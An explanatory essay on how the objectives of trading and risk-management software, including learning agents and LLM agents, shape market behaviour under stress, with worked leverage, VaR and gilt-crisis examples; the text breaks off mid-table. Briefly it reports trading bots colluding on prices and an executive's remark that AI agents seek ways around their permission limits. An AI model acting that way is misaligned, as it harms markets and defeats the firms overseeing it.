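# How the objectives of trading and risk-management AI affect market stress

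## What are these systems told to achieve, and what does it mean to absorb or transmit a shock?

Financial institutions use computer programs to decide, or to help people decide, what to buy and sell and how much risk to carry. Some of these programs are a few lines of arithmetic, while others learn from data or run on large language models. Each has a measurable objective, such as profit, a level of price variability, a maximum loss or a ratio of assets to debts. The objective its designers chose strongly affects what a program does during market stress, when prices fall fast and buyers become scarce.

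In a hypothetical example, two funds each hold £60m in shares and £40m in cash. Shares then fall by 10%, leaving each fund with £54m in shares and £94m in total.

The fixed-mix fund's program keeps shares at 60% of the total. Sixty per cent of £94m is £56.4m, so the program buys £2.4m of shares. The volatility-target fund's program keeps the variability of the whole fund at 12% a year. Before the fall, share prices varied by about 20% a year, so a 60% holding met the target (0.6 × 20% = 12%). The fall raises the measured variability of shares to 30%, which reduces the permitted holding to 12/30, or 40%. Forty per cent of £94m is £37.6m, so the program sells £16.4m of shares.

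Neither program forecasts share prices. The two funds had the same holdings and suffered the same loss, and one bought while the other sold only because their targets were different.

### Objectives, constraints and rewards

An objective function is the quantity that a system is built or trained to make as large or as small as possible. The fixed-mix fund's program minimizes the gap between the actual weight of shares and 60%. A constraint is a limit the system must stay within while pursuing its objective, such as a cap on borrowing. A reward is the score a learning agent receives after each action, which designers use to teach the agent its objective. A trading agent's reward might be each day's profit in pounds.

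Designers can often express the same goal as a constraint or as part of the reward, and the choice matters under stress. Suppose a fund wants no position that could lose more than £1m in a day. A constraint would force the program to cut any position over that limit at whatever price it can get. A penalty might instead deduct 50p from the reward for every £1 of possible loss above the limit. If a position has an expected profit of £300,000 and a possible loss of £1.4m, the program will then keep it, because the penalty is only £200,000, and the fund is exposed to a larger loss than its owners wanted. The safer choice is not obvious, and it may differ for the fund and for the market.

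A system can also have a mis-specified objective, a target it can meet in full while defeating the purpose behind it. A program rewarded for low measured risk, for instance, may move into assets whose risk the measure misses. Jonathan Hall, an outgoing member of the Financial Policy Committee (the Bank of England body that watches for threats to the financial system as a whole), discussed this kind of problem in a November 2026 speech. Legal 500's *AI In Financial Services* (2026) reports that he spoke of a "new age of delegation" but held that "principal-agent misalignment", the gap between what an owner wants and what the owner's delegate pursues, was nothing new. A human trader with a badly designed bonus has the same problem, but a fixed rule also carries out a flawed instruction exactly and immediately, in every firm that has installed it.

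### Fixed rules, learning agents and language models

Where the objective sits, and how easily an outsider can read it, depends on how the system was made.

With fixed rules, the designer writes the strategy itself, for example that the fund will hold 40% in shares if measured variability reaches 30%. Anyone who has the code and the holdings can calculate in advance what the program will sell in a given market fall. Both funds in the example above use fixed rules, as did most of the systems operating in past crises.

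In reinforcement learning, the designer writes the reward, and the agent develops a strategy by trading repeatedly in a simulated market or against recorded prices. Actions that earned more reward become more likely. A reward of "daily profit" does not settle whether the agent buys or sells when prices fall. The agent learns to buy if prices in the training data usually bounced back, and to sell if falls tended to continue. Designers can find out which it learned only by testing the trained agent in falling markets, and even those tests reveal little about how it would act in a fall unlike any it was trained or tested on. The strategies can also surprise their designers. Báo Mới's *AI trong ngành tài chính*, a Vietnamese news report on AI in British finance, describes a Wharton School study that warns of trading bots drifting into collusion on prices without any agreement, communication or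 intent.

An LLM agent is a large language model that reads information and chooses actions, such as trades, with little or no human approval. Its objective comes partly from a prompt and partly from training. A prompt might read "grow the portfolio and never lose more than 10%". This doesn't specify the period, the starting point for measuring the loss, or whether to start selling at a loss of 9% or wait. The model fills these gaps with habits it learned from the many texts about how investors behave in a crash and from later training towards helpful or cautious answers. The firm that wrote the prompt may know very little about these habits.

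Such agents may not stay within their written limits either. Báo Mới quotes Ron Minsky, co-head of technology at the trading firm Jane Street, describing a "serious security problem" in which AI agents look for ways around the limits on their permissions. This is one executive's remark, with no figure for how often it happens, but it is a reason to distinguish limits that appear only in an agent's instructions from those that separate software enforces by rejecting orders.

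### The test: which way does demand move?

A system absorbs a shock if it buys, or keeps quoting prices, when prices fall, which dampens the fall. It transmits the shock if it sells or stops quoting, which deepens or spreads the fall. The test is whether the system's net demand (purchases minus sales) rises or falls when the price falls. The fixed-mix fund's net demand rose by £2.4m, and the volatility-target fund's fell by £16.4m. An investor who does nothing has a net demand of zero and neither absorbs nor transmits the shock. For a firm that offers to trade with anyone, offers count as well as trades, because withdrawing its offers to buy leaves the next seller with a worse price even though the firm has sold nothing.

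Demand matters because of price impact, the change in price that a trade itself causes. Suppose that in some market every £100m of net selling lowers the price by 1%, and that bad news takes off an initial 4%. If the automated systems in that market together sell £50m for each 1% fall, they sell £200m, which costs another 2%. That fall sets off £100m of sales and another 1%, and so on, until the total reaches 8%. If the same systems bought £50m for each 1% fall, the total would settle at about 2.7%. In general,

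total fall = s / (1 − λk)

where s is the initial fall in per cent, k is the amount the systems sell for each 1% fall (negative if they buy), and λ is the further percentage fall that each pound of selling causes. Here λk is 0.5 for the sellers and −0.5 for the buyers. As λk approaches 1 the total grows without limit, which in practice means that the fall goes on until new buyers arrive or the exchange halts trading. The formula treats λ as constant, and that flatters a market under stress, where buyers are scarce and each sale moves the price further.

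Economists call this kind of danger endogenous risk because it comes from market participants' own reactions rather than from outside news. They call behaviour procyclical when it adds to the current market movement, as when people buy more in booms and sell more in falls.

A system may buy during a 3% fall but sell after a 10% fall because it has reached some constraint, so any judgment about whether it absorbs or transmits shocks has to state the size of the fall and the period. Absorbing a shock is also not always right. If a company's only factory has burned down, its shares should fall, and a program that keeps buying them as they fall delays the correct price and loses its owner's money.

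### The quantities in the targets

Volatility is the variability of prices, measured as the standard deviation of returns. A share that typically moves about 1% a day has an annual volatility of about 16%, because volatility grows with the square root of time and a year has about 252 trading days. A volatility target is a rule that reduces holdings when measured volatility rises and increases them when it falls.

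Leverage is assets divided by equity, the owner's own capital. A fund with £100m of assets, £80m of which it bought with borrowed money, has £20m of equity and a leverage of 5. If the assets lose 4% of their value, they are worth £96m, equity falls to £16m and leverage rises to 6. A fund with a leverage cap of 5 would now have to sell assets, even though it has borrowed nothing more.

Margin is the collateral an investor must post against a leveraged or derivative position. At a margin rate of 8%, a contract on £100,000 of shares requires £8,000. If the rate rises to 10%, the holder must post another £2,000, even if the contract has lost nothing.

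Value-at-risk (VaR) is the loss that a portfolio should exceed only with a stated small probability over a stated period. A one-day VaR of £2m at 1% means that losses should exceed £2m on about one trading day in a hundred, or two or three times a year. Expected shortfall is the average loss in a stated share of the worst cases, such as the worst 1%. If a bank loses more than £2m on just ten of 1,000 trading days, with losses of £2.5m on nine of them and £12.5m on the tenth, its VaR at 1% is £2m and its expected shortfall is £3.5m. If the loss on the tenth day were £50m instead, expected shortfall would rise to £7.25m but VaR would stay at £2m. This insensitivity to the size of extreme losses is one of several flaws that make VaR a risky target.

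### Who pursues which target

Financial institutions use the same few quantities, but they differ in which ones they treat as goals and which as limits. The table shows typical cases, though individual firms vary a good deal.

| Institution | Main objective | Usual constraints | How a fall in prices reaches it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hedge fund | Return for its investors | Leverage caps, margin, loss limits, sometimes a volatility target | Lenders want more collateral and investors may withdraw money |
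| Bank | Profit on shareholders' capital | Regulatory capital ratios; VaR or expected-shortfall limits on trading desks | Losses reduce capital while measured risk goes up |
| Pension fund | Enough assets to pay the promised pensions | A set mix of assets; margin on derivatives | The set mix calls for buying, margin on derivatives may call for selling |
| Market maker | The gap between its buying and selling prices | Caps on the stock of securities it holds and on daily losses | Wider gaps make trading more profitable, but its stock fills up |
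| Clearing house | Enough collateral to survive the default of a member | Margin rules, often built on VaR or expected shortfall | Higher volatility leads it to call for more margin |

A market maker is a trader that continuously offers to buy and sell. A clearing house stands between the two sides of a contract and guarantees each against the other's default. It is an unusual case in the table because it hardly trades. Its net demand barely changes when prices fall, but its margin calls can make other institutions sell. The pension fund is unusual for a different reason, which is that two of its rules can conflict in the same week.

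How much these targets matter at any time depends on how much money is traded to meet them. The Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* (July 2026) records a significant rise in hedge fund leverage in equity markets. The Bank saw risks to the prime brokers (the banks that finance hedge funds) and to other markets in which the same funds hold positions, such as government debt. It also noted rapid growth in leveraged exchange-traded funds, which promise a fixed multiple of an index's return and follow a fixed rule to deliver it. Neither the rise in leverage nor the growth of these funds requires machine learning.

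### How far AI acts alone in finance

The most detailed recent evidence on learning systems and LLM agents comes from Britain, where the Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) released their fourth survey of the industry, the Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2026), on 26 October. DIGIT's *How Autonomous Are AI Agents in UK Finance?* (2026) gives the fullest press account. Of 196 firms that replied, 86% used AI, against 75% in 2024. Only 105 firms completed the full survey with its detailed questions about agents, and 80% of those had deployed some. A firm could report several levels of autonomy at once:

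| What the agents may do | Share of the 105 firms |
|---|---|
| Support decisions that people make | 80% |
| Carry out actions within predefined rules | 46% |
| Act with conditional autonomy, with human approval for certain actions | 22% |
| Start and carry out actions with limited human involvement | 2% |

Two per cent of 105 is about two firms. The figures also cover every kind of work a bank or insurer does, and the most common uses were coding and office productivity. For sensitive tasks such as executing trades or initiating payments, DIGIT reports that no more than 9% of firms expected to use agents, even counting plans for the coming year. The large trading houses appear equally wary. According to Báo Mới, JPMorgan, Goldman Sachs, Citadel and Bridgewater all forbid their AI agents to make trading decisions on their own.

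Legal 500 points out that the results describe the firms that answered, not the whole sector. The comparison with 2024 also needs care because both the respondents and the questions changed. Averages across firms hide how uneven adoption is. Lewis Silkin's *Key Lessons From The Bank Of England And FCA's 2026 Survey* (2026) reports that the top ten respondents had 43% of all reported AI systems and 62% of those that firms rated most important to their business. If one very large bank gave its agents more freedom, it might well move a market while barely changing the survey percentages.

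In surveys elsewhere, the share of financial firms using AI agents varies with who is asked. Hong Kong's securities regulator questioned 20 large institutions and their 78 licensed affiliates in July and August 2026. HK01's *代理型AI席捲金融業！證監調查* reports that 30% already used agents and another 25% were testing them, in some cases for trading-related work. HK01's *GenAI港金融機構應用比例激增至90% 金融學院* covers a separate Hong Kong study, based on questionnaires and interviews from January to July, which found only 13% using agents and 56% planning to. In a global survey, around 21% of firms were beyond the pilot stage. The law firm Burges Salmon, in *An eye on AI in financial services*, thinks these are probably mostly financial technology companies using specialised products.

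A volatility rule like the one in the opening example can sell £16.4m of shares without anyone's approval, but it would hardly count as an AI agent, so the British 2% is not the share of finance that runs without human involvement. Human approval also does not determine which way a firm trades. If an agent recommends selling and a trader agrees every time, the firm transmits the shock just as it would if the agent had sent the order.

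The inherited part of an LLM agent's objective usually comes from an outside supplier, so the survey's findings on suppliers are relevant here too. Lewis Silkin reports that 77% of firms relied on deep technical understanding for AI systems they had built themselves, but only 24% did for systems they had bought, where most relied on the vendor's assurances. Three companies accounted for 54% of the reported relationships with suppliers of AI models. Firms that write different prompts may therefore have agents that share much of their inherited objective. In November 2026 the Financial Policy Committee examined what could happen when many AI agents respond to similar information. Business Quarter's *Bank warns over autonomous financial AI* (2026) reports the committee's warning that increasingly autonomous systems could amplify volatility and strains on liquidity. Few agents are allowed to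 trade yet, so the warning is about where deployment is heading. In past crises, automated selling came largely from fixed rules, many of them tied to leverage.

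## Why does a solvency or leverage target force sales when prices fall?

When a firm's assets lose value, its debts stay the same, so the whole loss comes out of its own capital. If the firm targets a fixed ratio of assets to capital, it then has to sell assets worth several times the loss.

A firm with a target leverage of 10 might have £100m of assets, funded by £10m of equity and £90m of debt. If prices fall by 1%, its assets are worth £99m and it still owes £90m, so its equity falls to £9m and its leverage rises to 11. At the target leverage, £9m of equity supports only £90m of assets, so the firm must sell £9m of assets, nine times its £1m loss, and use the proceeds to repay debt.

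The required sale is always the firm's loss multiplied by its leverage minus one. If prices fall by a fraction r, a firm with assets A and a target leverage of L, which it was meeting before the fall, loses rA. The loss lowers its permitted assets by L × rA, but its actual assets have fallen by only rA, so it has to sell the difference, (L − 1)rA. At a leverage of 2, a firm sells as much as it lost, and at a leverage of 30, it sells 29 times as much.

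The firm could also close the gap by raising £0.9m from shareholders, much less than it would have to sell in assets. Its equity would then be £9.9m, enough to support the full £99m. But Aymanns and Farmer (2014), in *The dynamics of the leverage cycle*, note that selling assets can be much easier and faster than raising equity, particularly when market risk is growing.

A leverage target also makes a firm buy when prices rise. After a 1% rise, the same firm would have £11m of equity and would borrow to buy another £9m of assets. A leverage cap forces only sales, and only by firms that have reached it. The difference may be small in practice, because borrowing raises the return on shareholders' capital, so firms that want the highest return stay close to their cap.

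### How a VaR limit adds to the sales

Many institutions let measured risk decide how much leverage they may have. A bank might require that its value-at-risk never exceed its equity. VaR grows in proportion to volatility, so the permitted leverage is inversely proportional to it:

L = α / σ

Here σ is the volatility of the bank's portfolio over the VaR period, and α depends on the chosen probability and on how common the bank thinks extreme losses are. For a VaR at 1%, Aymanns and Farmer calculate that α is about 0.42 if returns follow the normal bell curve, and about 0.14 if extreme losses are as frequent as they can be at a given volatility. A bank that assumes the second case borrows much less than one that assumes the first, but both cut their leverage by the same proportion when volatility rises.

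With an α of 0.42, a volatility of 4.2% permits a leverage of 10. If the 1% fall in prices also raises measured volatility by a fifth, to about 5%, permitted leverage drops to 8.33, and £9m of equity supports £75m of assets.

| | Assets | Equity | Permitted leverage | Permitted assets | Sales |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the fall | £100m | £10m | 10 | £100m | none |
| After a 1% fall, fixed leverage target | £99m | £9m | 10 | £90m | £9m |
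| After a 1% fall, VaR limit, volatility up 20% | £99m | £9m | 8.33 | £75m | £24m |

Of the £24m, the loss accounts for £9m and the higher risk estimate for £15m. If volatility had risen by a fifth without any loss, the bank would still have had to sell £16.7m, so overestimating volatility can force sales by itself.

### When the sales move the price

One small firm can sell £9m without moving the price. Suppose instead that A stands for the combined holdings of all the firms that follow the rule, and that each £1m they sell lowers the price by a fraction λ. Each fall then causes a further one λ(L − 1)A times as large, and the earlier formula for price impact becomes

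total fall = first fall / (1 − λ(L − 1)A)

If firms hold £100m of assets at a leverage of 10, and each £1m of sales lowers the price by 0.05%, the product is 0.0005 × 9 × 100, or 0.45. Each 1% fall therefore forces sales that lower the price by a further 0.45%, and an initial 1% fall grows to 1.8% in total. Doubling leverage to 20 raises the product to 0.95, and the same initial fall grows to 20%. That is eleven times the total fall at a leverage of 10, and four times the fall that would wipe out the firms' equity.

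As the product approaches 1, the total again grows without limit. At 1 or more, the selling stops only when the firms run out of assets or go bankrupt, or when a buyer with no leverage target steps in.

The formula is reliable only for small falls, because it keeps A constant although the firms own less after each round of sales. If each £1m sold lowers the price by 0.1% and leverage is 10, the product is 0.9 and the formula gives a total fall of 10%. Recalculating the holdings after every round gives a fall of about 4%, by which point the firms have sold £31m of their £100m. A rise in λ under stress would make the fall larger, so the formula can overstate or understate it.

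A VaR limit can push a stable market past the threshold. If each £1m of sales lowers the price by 0.05%, the £9m of sales in the table lower it by another 0.45%, and the selling dies out. The £24m of sales under the VaR limit lower it by 1.2%, which is more than the fall that caused them. If each further fall raised measured volatility at the same rate, the selling would at first accelerate.

### Risk that comes from the limits

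VaR limits create endogenous risk because the sales they force add to the volatility they are meant to guard against. In *Endogenous and Systemic Risk*, Danielsson, Shin and Zigrand (2010) describe the resulting level of risk as a fixed point, where the risk traders perceive equals the risk their reactions produce.

Suppose that outside news alone would make a price vary by 10% a year, and that traders' reactions add half of the volatility they perceive. When they perceive 10%, actual volatility is 15%. Once they notice the 15%, actual volatility rises to 17.5%, and so on until it settles at 20%, where perceived and actual volatility are equal. Half of the final volatility comes from the traders, even though each of them has measured risk correctly.

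In *Asset Price Dynamics with Value-at-Risk Constrained Traders*, Zigrand, Danielsson and Shin (2001) simulated a market with and without VaR limits. They found that prices under the limits were lower and more volatile, with deeper and longer troughs. The differences were considerable in some runs.

*Risk Appetite and Endogenous Risk* (Zigrand, Shin and Danielsson, 2010) solves a version of the model exactly. Its traders are risk-neutral (they care only about average profit), yet the market behaves as if their appetite for risk rose and fell. Prices of different assets also begin to move together even when the news about each is independent, presumably because a trader who has lost money on one asset must cut back on others. *Balance sheet capacity and endogenous risk* (Danielsson, Shin and Zigrand, 2011) adds that under such limits, banks' total capital determines how much the sector can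 hold. After large losses, the sector is least able to buy just when others want to sell.

These theoretical results about traders under a fixed limit don't require fear, error or bad forecasting, so there is no obvious reason they would change if software under the same limit replaced the traders.

### Loss spirals and margin spirals

A firm with no leverage target of its own can still be forced to sell, because its lenders impose one. Brunnermeier and Pedersen (2009), in *Market Liquidity and Funding Liquidity*, modelled the link between how easily traders can borrow and how easily everyone can trade. Traders who buy from hurried sellers need to borrow money, and the amount lenders will lend depends partly on how easily they could sell the collateral.

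The slides for Brunnermeier and Pedersen's *Market & Funding Liquidity* use the example of a £100 share against which a trader can borrow £90, so that each share ties up £10 of the trader's own money as margin. A trader with £1m of capital could hold 100,000 such shares. If the price drops to £99, the trader loses £100,000, and the remaining £900,000 covers the margin on only 90,000 shares. The trader has to sell 10,000 shares, which may lower the price and cause further losses, a process called a loss spiral.

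A margin spiral starts when the lender also becomes more cautious and raises the margin. If the margin rises from £10 to £12 a share, £900,000 covers only 75,000 shares, so a trader holding 100,000 has to sell 25,000. With fewer traders able to buy, the market becomes less liquid, and lenders respond by raising margins again. Brunnermeier and Pedersen show that margins rose within a few days of Black Monday, the stock market crash of October 1987.

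The two spirals reinforce each other, and in the model a very small loss of funding can make a liquid market suddenly illiquid. This happens only under certain conditions and depends heavily on what lenders believe. If they know that a price dropped only because somebody needed cash, they can expect it to recover, so they have less reason to ask for more margin. Lenders who can't tell a hurried sale from bad news about the asset see only that its price has become more volatile, and may ask for more margin as a result.

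Margin therefore affects systems whatever their objective. If a program designed only to make a profit can't meet a margin call, it has to sell, even if its strategy is to buy after prices fall.

### What banks did in 2008

*Procyclical Leverage and Value-at-Risk* (Adrian and Shin, 2014) tests whether banks behave as if they had a VaR limit. It uses quarterly figures for five large American investment banks and three large American commercial banks with big trading operations. People ran these banks, so the evidence is about how people, rather than AI, apply risk rules.

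If a bank keeps its VaR equal to its equity, its leverage should fall when markets become riskier, while the ratio of VaR to equity should stay level. This is roughly what happened in the crisis. VaR per dollar of assets rose by more than five standard deviations, based on its variation before 2007. Average leverage fell by more than five standard deviations between the second and fourth quarters of 2008, while the ratio of VaR to equity barely changed.

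Banks could have reached the same ratio by raising capital. But for the wider group of American securities dealers between 1990 and 2012, Adrian and Shin found that almost every dollar of change in assets was matched by a dollar of change in debt, while equity hardly changed. The firms grew by borrowing and shrank by repaying debt, as the firm in the worked example does.

The VaR rule fits individual firms less closely. Under an exact VaR rule, leverage would fall by about 1% for each 1% increase in VaR per dollar of assets. Among the five investment banks, it fell by 0.38% to 0.48%, although the relationship across all eight was close to one-for-one during the crisis. In the earlier example, a bank whose leverage fell by 0.4% for each 1% increase would sell about £15m. This is less than the £24m it would sell under an exact VaR rule, but still well above the £9m it would sell under a fixed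 leverage target.

The timing leaves the cause of the deleveraging uncertain. Banks calculate VaR from past data, so their reported figures lagged. VaR per dollar of assets peaked only in June 2009, after most of the deleveraging was over. Internal VaR limits may have caused some of it, but lenders who demanded more collateral in the autumn of 2008 could have produced the same pattern.

The results also depend on using book equity, the accounting value of assets minus debts. If equity is measured instead by the stock market value of the banks' shares, leverage rises in bad times because share prices collapse. Adrian and Shin prefer book equity because they study how much banks lend, and it is also the relevant measure for forced sales.

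### Crashes without outside shocks

The spirals described so far need an initial loss. To test whether VaR limits could cause booms and crashes without one, Aymanns and Farmer simulated a bank that trades three stocks with an unleveraged investor, which represents the rest of the market. The bank estimates risk from past prices, giving more weight to recent ones, and sets its leverage in inverse proportion to that estimate.

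In one run, the bank let its leverage drift, and share prices moved only mildly. In another run with the same starting conditions, the bank followed the VaR rule, and prices repeatedly climbed slowly and then collapsed. These swings were much larger than those in the shares' dividends.

The cycle begins in a calm market, when the last crash fades from the data, measured volatility declines and the bank is allowed to borrow more. It buys shares, and their price rises steadily, which keeps measured volatility low. Leverage keeps growing until a small disturbance raises measured volatility. The bank then has to sell shares, which lowers the price, sharply raises measured volatility and forces the bank to sell more. In the simulations, perceived risk was lowest just before each crash.

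The formula L = α/σ explains why the end is so abrupt. With an α of 0.42, an increase in volatility from 10% to 11% lowers permitted leverage from 4.2 to 3.8, while an increase from 2% to 3% lowers it from 21 to 14. The same one-point rise in measured volatility therefore forces far larger sales after a long calm.

Aymanns, Caccioli and colleagues (2015), in *Taming the Basel Leverage Cycle*, removed all randomness from a similar model, and crashes still occurred about every 15 years. With random shocks restored, they occurred about every ten years. The researchers named the pattern after the Basel rules, the international standards for bank capital, which let banks use VaR to set their capital requirements.

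The realistic interval is weaker evidence than it seems because the researchers chose the bank's riskiness and size to make cycles last roughly ten years and prices roughly halve in a crash. This required a bank leverage of about 6, when real banks were nearer 20, which the researchers call a clear weakness. The model shows that a VaR rule can generate crashes without bad news, but it can't establish that this happened in 2008.

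The banks in the leverage-cycle models rely on past prices, so they overshoot in both directions, whereas the traders in the work of Danielsson and his colleagues anticipate volatility correctly and settle at the fixed point. Automated risk systems that estimate volatility from a window of past returns are more like the banks.

Whether the model is stable depends mainly on the bank's market power, which is roughly its leverage multiplied by its size relative to other investors. This is close to the (L − 1)A of the amplification formula. The price settles down if market power is below a critical level, but the cycles begin once it is above that level. At still higher leverage, the price goes to zero or to infinity. Aymanns and colleagues also found that the bank's speed of adjustment has a large effect, with the market staying stable at higher leverage when the bank moves more slowly towards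 its target.

### The gilt crisis of September 2022

The clearest recent case involved British pension schemes and government bonds, known as gilts. Leverage limits and collateral contracts caused the selling, not learning systems. Much of what follows comes from a letter to Parliament's Treasury Committee by Cunliffe (2022), the Bank of England's deputy governor for financial stability.

A defined-benefit scheme promises its members set pensions, often decades ahead. When long-term interest rates rise, the scheme needs less money today to pay a pension in 2050, so its liabilities shrink. Long-dated gilts also lose value, because a bond's price falls when its yield (the return to a new buyer) rises. If a scheme holds enough gilts, its assets and liabilities therefore move together. This approach is called liability-driven investment (LDI), and British schemes had over £1 trillion in it.

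Many schemes also wanted shares and other assets with higher returns. LDI funds let them invest in both these assets and gilts by buying the gilts with borrowed money, often through repo, a loan with the gilts as collateral. The schemes used this leverage to try to make their solvency more secure.

Cunliffe gives a stylized example of a fund with leverage of 2 whose gilts lose about 30% of their value. The sums below are invented but follow the same pattern. The value of the scheme's pension promises falls 30%, as the gilts do, and its other assets lose 10%.

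| | Before yields rise | After yields rise |
|---|---|---|
| Gilts in the LDI fund | £40m | £28m |
| LDI fund's debt | £20m | £20m |
| LDI fund's capital | £20m | £8m |
| Scheme's other assets | £60m | £54m |
| Pension promises | £100m | £70m |
| Scheme's deficit | £20m | £8m |
| LDI fund's leverage | 2 | 3.5 |

The scheme is better off, since its deficit has shrunk from £20m to £8m. But the LDI fund's leverage has risen from 2 to 3.5, and to return to 2 the fund must sell £12m of gilts or get £6m from the scheme. The scheme can afford the £6m because it owns £54m of other assets, but the money may arrive too late.

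In September 2022 the UK government announced a growth plan with large unfunded tax cuts. Gilt yields were already rising, and they then moved faster than in any earlier episode in the Bank of England's data.

| Date | Long-dated gilt yields, in percentage points | Events |
|---|---|---|
| 22 September | up about 0.2 | Bank of England's interest rate decision |
| 23 September | up 0.3 | Growth plan; LDI managers voice first concerns |
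| 26 September | up about 0.5 | LDI managers warn of large forced sales |
| 27 September | down 0.2 in the morning, then up 0.67 by evening | Managers say several funds will probably have negative net assets |
| 28 September | down more than 1 | The Bank announces that it will buy gilts |

The 30-year yield rose 1.6 percentage points in a few days. Cunliffe reports that regulators' tests and funds' own risk management had assumed a rise of at most one point over such a short time. Before that week, the largest one-day rise since 2000 had been 0.29 points.

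On 26 September the managers' warnings implied at least £50bn of extra sales of long-dated gilts, in a market where about £12bn normally changed hands each day. The figure relies on what the managers told the Bank, and they had reason to want its support. But some funds had already tried to sell gilts and found no buyers. The Bank feared a loss spiral, in which sales would push yields up, reduce the funds' capital further and force more sales. If the funds defaulted, the banks that had lent to them would take the gilts and probably sell them too.

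The pressure was worst in pooled funds, where many small and medium-sized schemes invested together. The funds were losing capital much faster than so many separate schemes could replace it.

The Bank offered to buy up to £5bn of long-dated gilts a day until 14 October. In its first six auctions it bought only £3.7bn of the £10.4bn that investors offered. It later raised the limit on each auction, changed its lending facilities and began to buy index-linked gilts, whose payments follow inflation (Cunliffe, 2022, second letter). Purchases had reached £19.3bn when the auctions ended (HM Treasury, 2022). The Bank's governor, Bailey (2023), said that £7.2bn of this went on index-linked gilts, and judged that the purchases had restored the market and given LDI funds time to rebuild their capital.

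The Bank's purchases came to less than two-fifths of the £50bn of sales that the managers had warned of. If that figure was about right, most of those sales became unnecessary once prices recovered, as one would expect if much of the selling pressure came from the spiral, though nobody can observe what would have happened without the purchases.

The gilt market faced a similar test in the spring of 2026, when war in the Middle East drove up energy prices and hedge funds cut their holdings. The Bank of England estimates that they sold about twice as much as pension funds and insurers had sold in 2022 before the Bank intervened. Their sales amplified some of the moves in yields, but the market kept working.

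The hedge funds sold over a month, while the 2022 sales happened within a week. Margin calls on interest rate derivatives were also far smaller. Institutions other than banks faced calls of around £0.4bn between 27 February and 9 March, compared with about £13bn in 2022. Pension funds, insurers and asset managers bought much of what the hedge funds sold, and LDI funds, which now had larger buffers, withstood the stress. The episode fits the finding of Aymanns and colleagues that slow adjustment is safer, though speed was not the only difference. Long-term yields rose less than in 2022, and pension funds and insurers gained on some of their contracts because inflation was higher.

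### What happens to a firm that does not sell

A firm that ignores its leverage limit may fail. If the firm in the first example loses 5% and keeps all its assets, it has £95m of assets and £5m of equity, and another fall of 5.3% would bankrupt it. If it instead sells £45m of assets to return to a leverage of 10, it can survive a further fall of up to 10%. Aymanns and Farmer call their passive bank, which never has to sell, unrealistic because its leverage would eventually rise so high that it defaulted.

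The limits also protect lenders. In Adrian and Shin's theory to explain their data, a bank can secretly choose worse assets that have a small chance of a very large gain. Its shareholders would keep the gain, while its creditors would bear much of the loss. Creditors therefore limit their lending so that the bank still prefers the good assets. Under fairly general assumptions about extreme losses, this limit keeps the bank's probability of failure constant, exactly as a VaR rule does. If a regulator abolished VaR limits, lenders might impose them anyway. Cunliffe describes the damage that margin calls did in 2022 but still calls margin requirements vital for managing the risk that a counterparty defaults.

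A firm's assets may reach the market even if it refuses to sell them. If the firm fails, its creditors seize the collateral and may sell it all at once.

These arguments are strongest for a small firm, whose sales hardly affect the price. When many firms sell together, the sales that protect each creditor lower the value of the collateral that all the others hold. Aymanns and colleagues compared leverage rules by the size of the bank's worst losses at a given average leverage. A VaR rule did best when the bank was small, its leverage was low and outside shocks were large. When the bank was large or highly leveraged, a nearly constant leverage target did better, because the bank's own selling had become the main source of risk.

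The effect of a VaR rule may also depend on the kind of shock. *Endogenous Defaults, Value-at-Risk and the Business Cycle* (Samiri, 2024) modelled an economy in which companies default on bank loans. The VaR rule made loans more expensive by an amount that moved with the business cycle, which amplified shocks to the economy. But in some circumstances, the rule reduced the effect on banks of changes in default rates.

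### When a solvency target absorbs shocks

A firm with plenty of capital can meet its solvency target without selling. Suppose an investor has £100m of assets, £60m of debts and a leverage cap of 5. Its leverage is 2.5, and a 10% fall in the value of its assets raises it to 3. This is still below the cap, so the investor can keep its assets or buy more from those who have to sell. In the leverage-cycle models, the crash ends when an unleveraged fund buys shares because they have become cheap.

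Long-dated liabilities reduce the pressure to sell in two ways. Creditors can't demand their money early, so the firm can wait for prices to recover. And if prices fall because interest rates have risen, the liabilities lose value too. A pension scheme may then be more solvent after the fall and able to buy bonds, as pension funds and insurers did in 2026. But if share prices collapse while interest rates fall, the scheme's assets shrink and its liabilities grow, and its solvency target may add to the pressure to sell shares.

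The absence of margin calls matters because a margin call requires a firm to find cash within days or even hours, whatever its long-run position. The pension schemes of 2022 had long-dated liabilities, and many became more solvent as yields rose. But their LDI funds had little capital and faced daily demands for collateral. Because the leverage limit applied only to the fund and did not reflect the scheme's improved solvency, an arrangement meant to make pensions safer ended up threatening the gilt market.

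Capital delays forced selling but does not rule it out. The investor with £100m of assets and £60m of debts reaches its leverage cap of 5 when its assets fall to £75m. Until then, it can hold or buy. If prices fall by another 1%, it loses £0.75m and must sell £3m of assets.

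## Do volatility targets and loss limits deepen market falls?

A fund with no debts never faces a margin call, but it may still have to sell in a falling market because of its own rules. Many funds promise their investors a steady level of risk or a limit on losses, and they have to trade whenever prices move to keep that promise. Perold and Sharpe (1988), in *Dynamic Strategies for Asset Allocation*, compared several fixed rules of this kind for a fund divided between shares and safe government bills.

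A buy-and-hold fund does nothing after a fall. A constant-mix fund, such as the fixed-mix fund in the opening example, buys shares to restore their weight. Portfolio insurance sells them. Under the simplest version, the investor chooses a floor, which is the value the fund should never fall below, and holds shares worth a fixed multiple of the cushion, the amount by which the fund exceeds the floor:

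shares held = m × (V − F)

A fund can limit its losses by setting a floor and holding shares worth a fixed multiple of its cushion, the amount by which its value exceeds the floor. A £100m fund with a floor of £80m and a multiplier of 5 has a cushion of £20m, so it holds £100m in shares. If shares fall by 5%, the fund is worth £95m and its cushion shrinks to £15m, so it can hold only £75m in shares. It has to sell £20m of shares, four times its loss.

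A bank with a leverage target of 5 would sell the same amount. The floor corresponds to the bank's debt and the cushion to its equity, so a debt-free fund that uses portfolio insurance trades as if it had debts.

Perold and Sharpe show that the other rules are special cases of the same formula. A floor of zero and a multiplier of 0.6 give a 60% constant mix. A multiplier of 1, with a floor equal to the money in bills, gives buy-and-hold. If a fund holds shares worth E and their price falls by a fraction r, then

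sale = (m − 1) × r × E

The fund sells if m is above 1 and buys if m is below 1.

The formula also covers leveraged funds that rebalance daily. A fund of size S that promises m times each day's return must hold m × S in shares, so after a fall of r it sells m(m − 1) × r × S. A fund that promises twice the market's return sells 2% of its own size for each 1% fall, and one that promises three times the return sells 6%. An inverse fund, which gains when the market falls, has an m of −1 and also sells 2%, because −1 × −2 is 2. Leveraged and inverse funds therefore both sell when the market falls, although their investors have made opposite bets.

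The table shows what each rule requires of a £100m fund when shares fall by 5%.

| Rule | Shares held before the fall | Trade after the fall |
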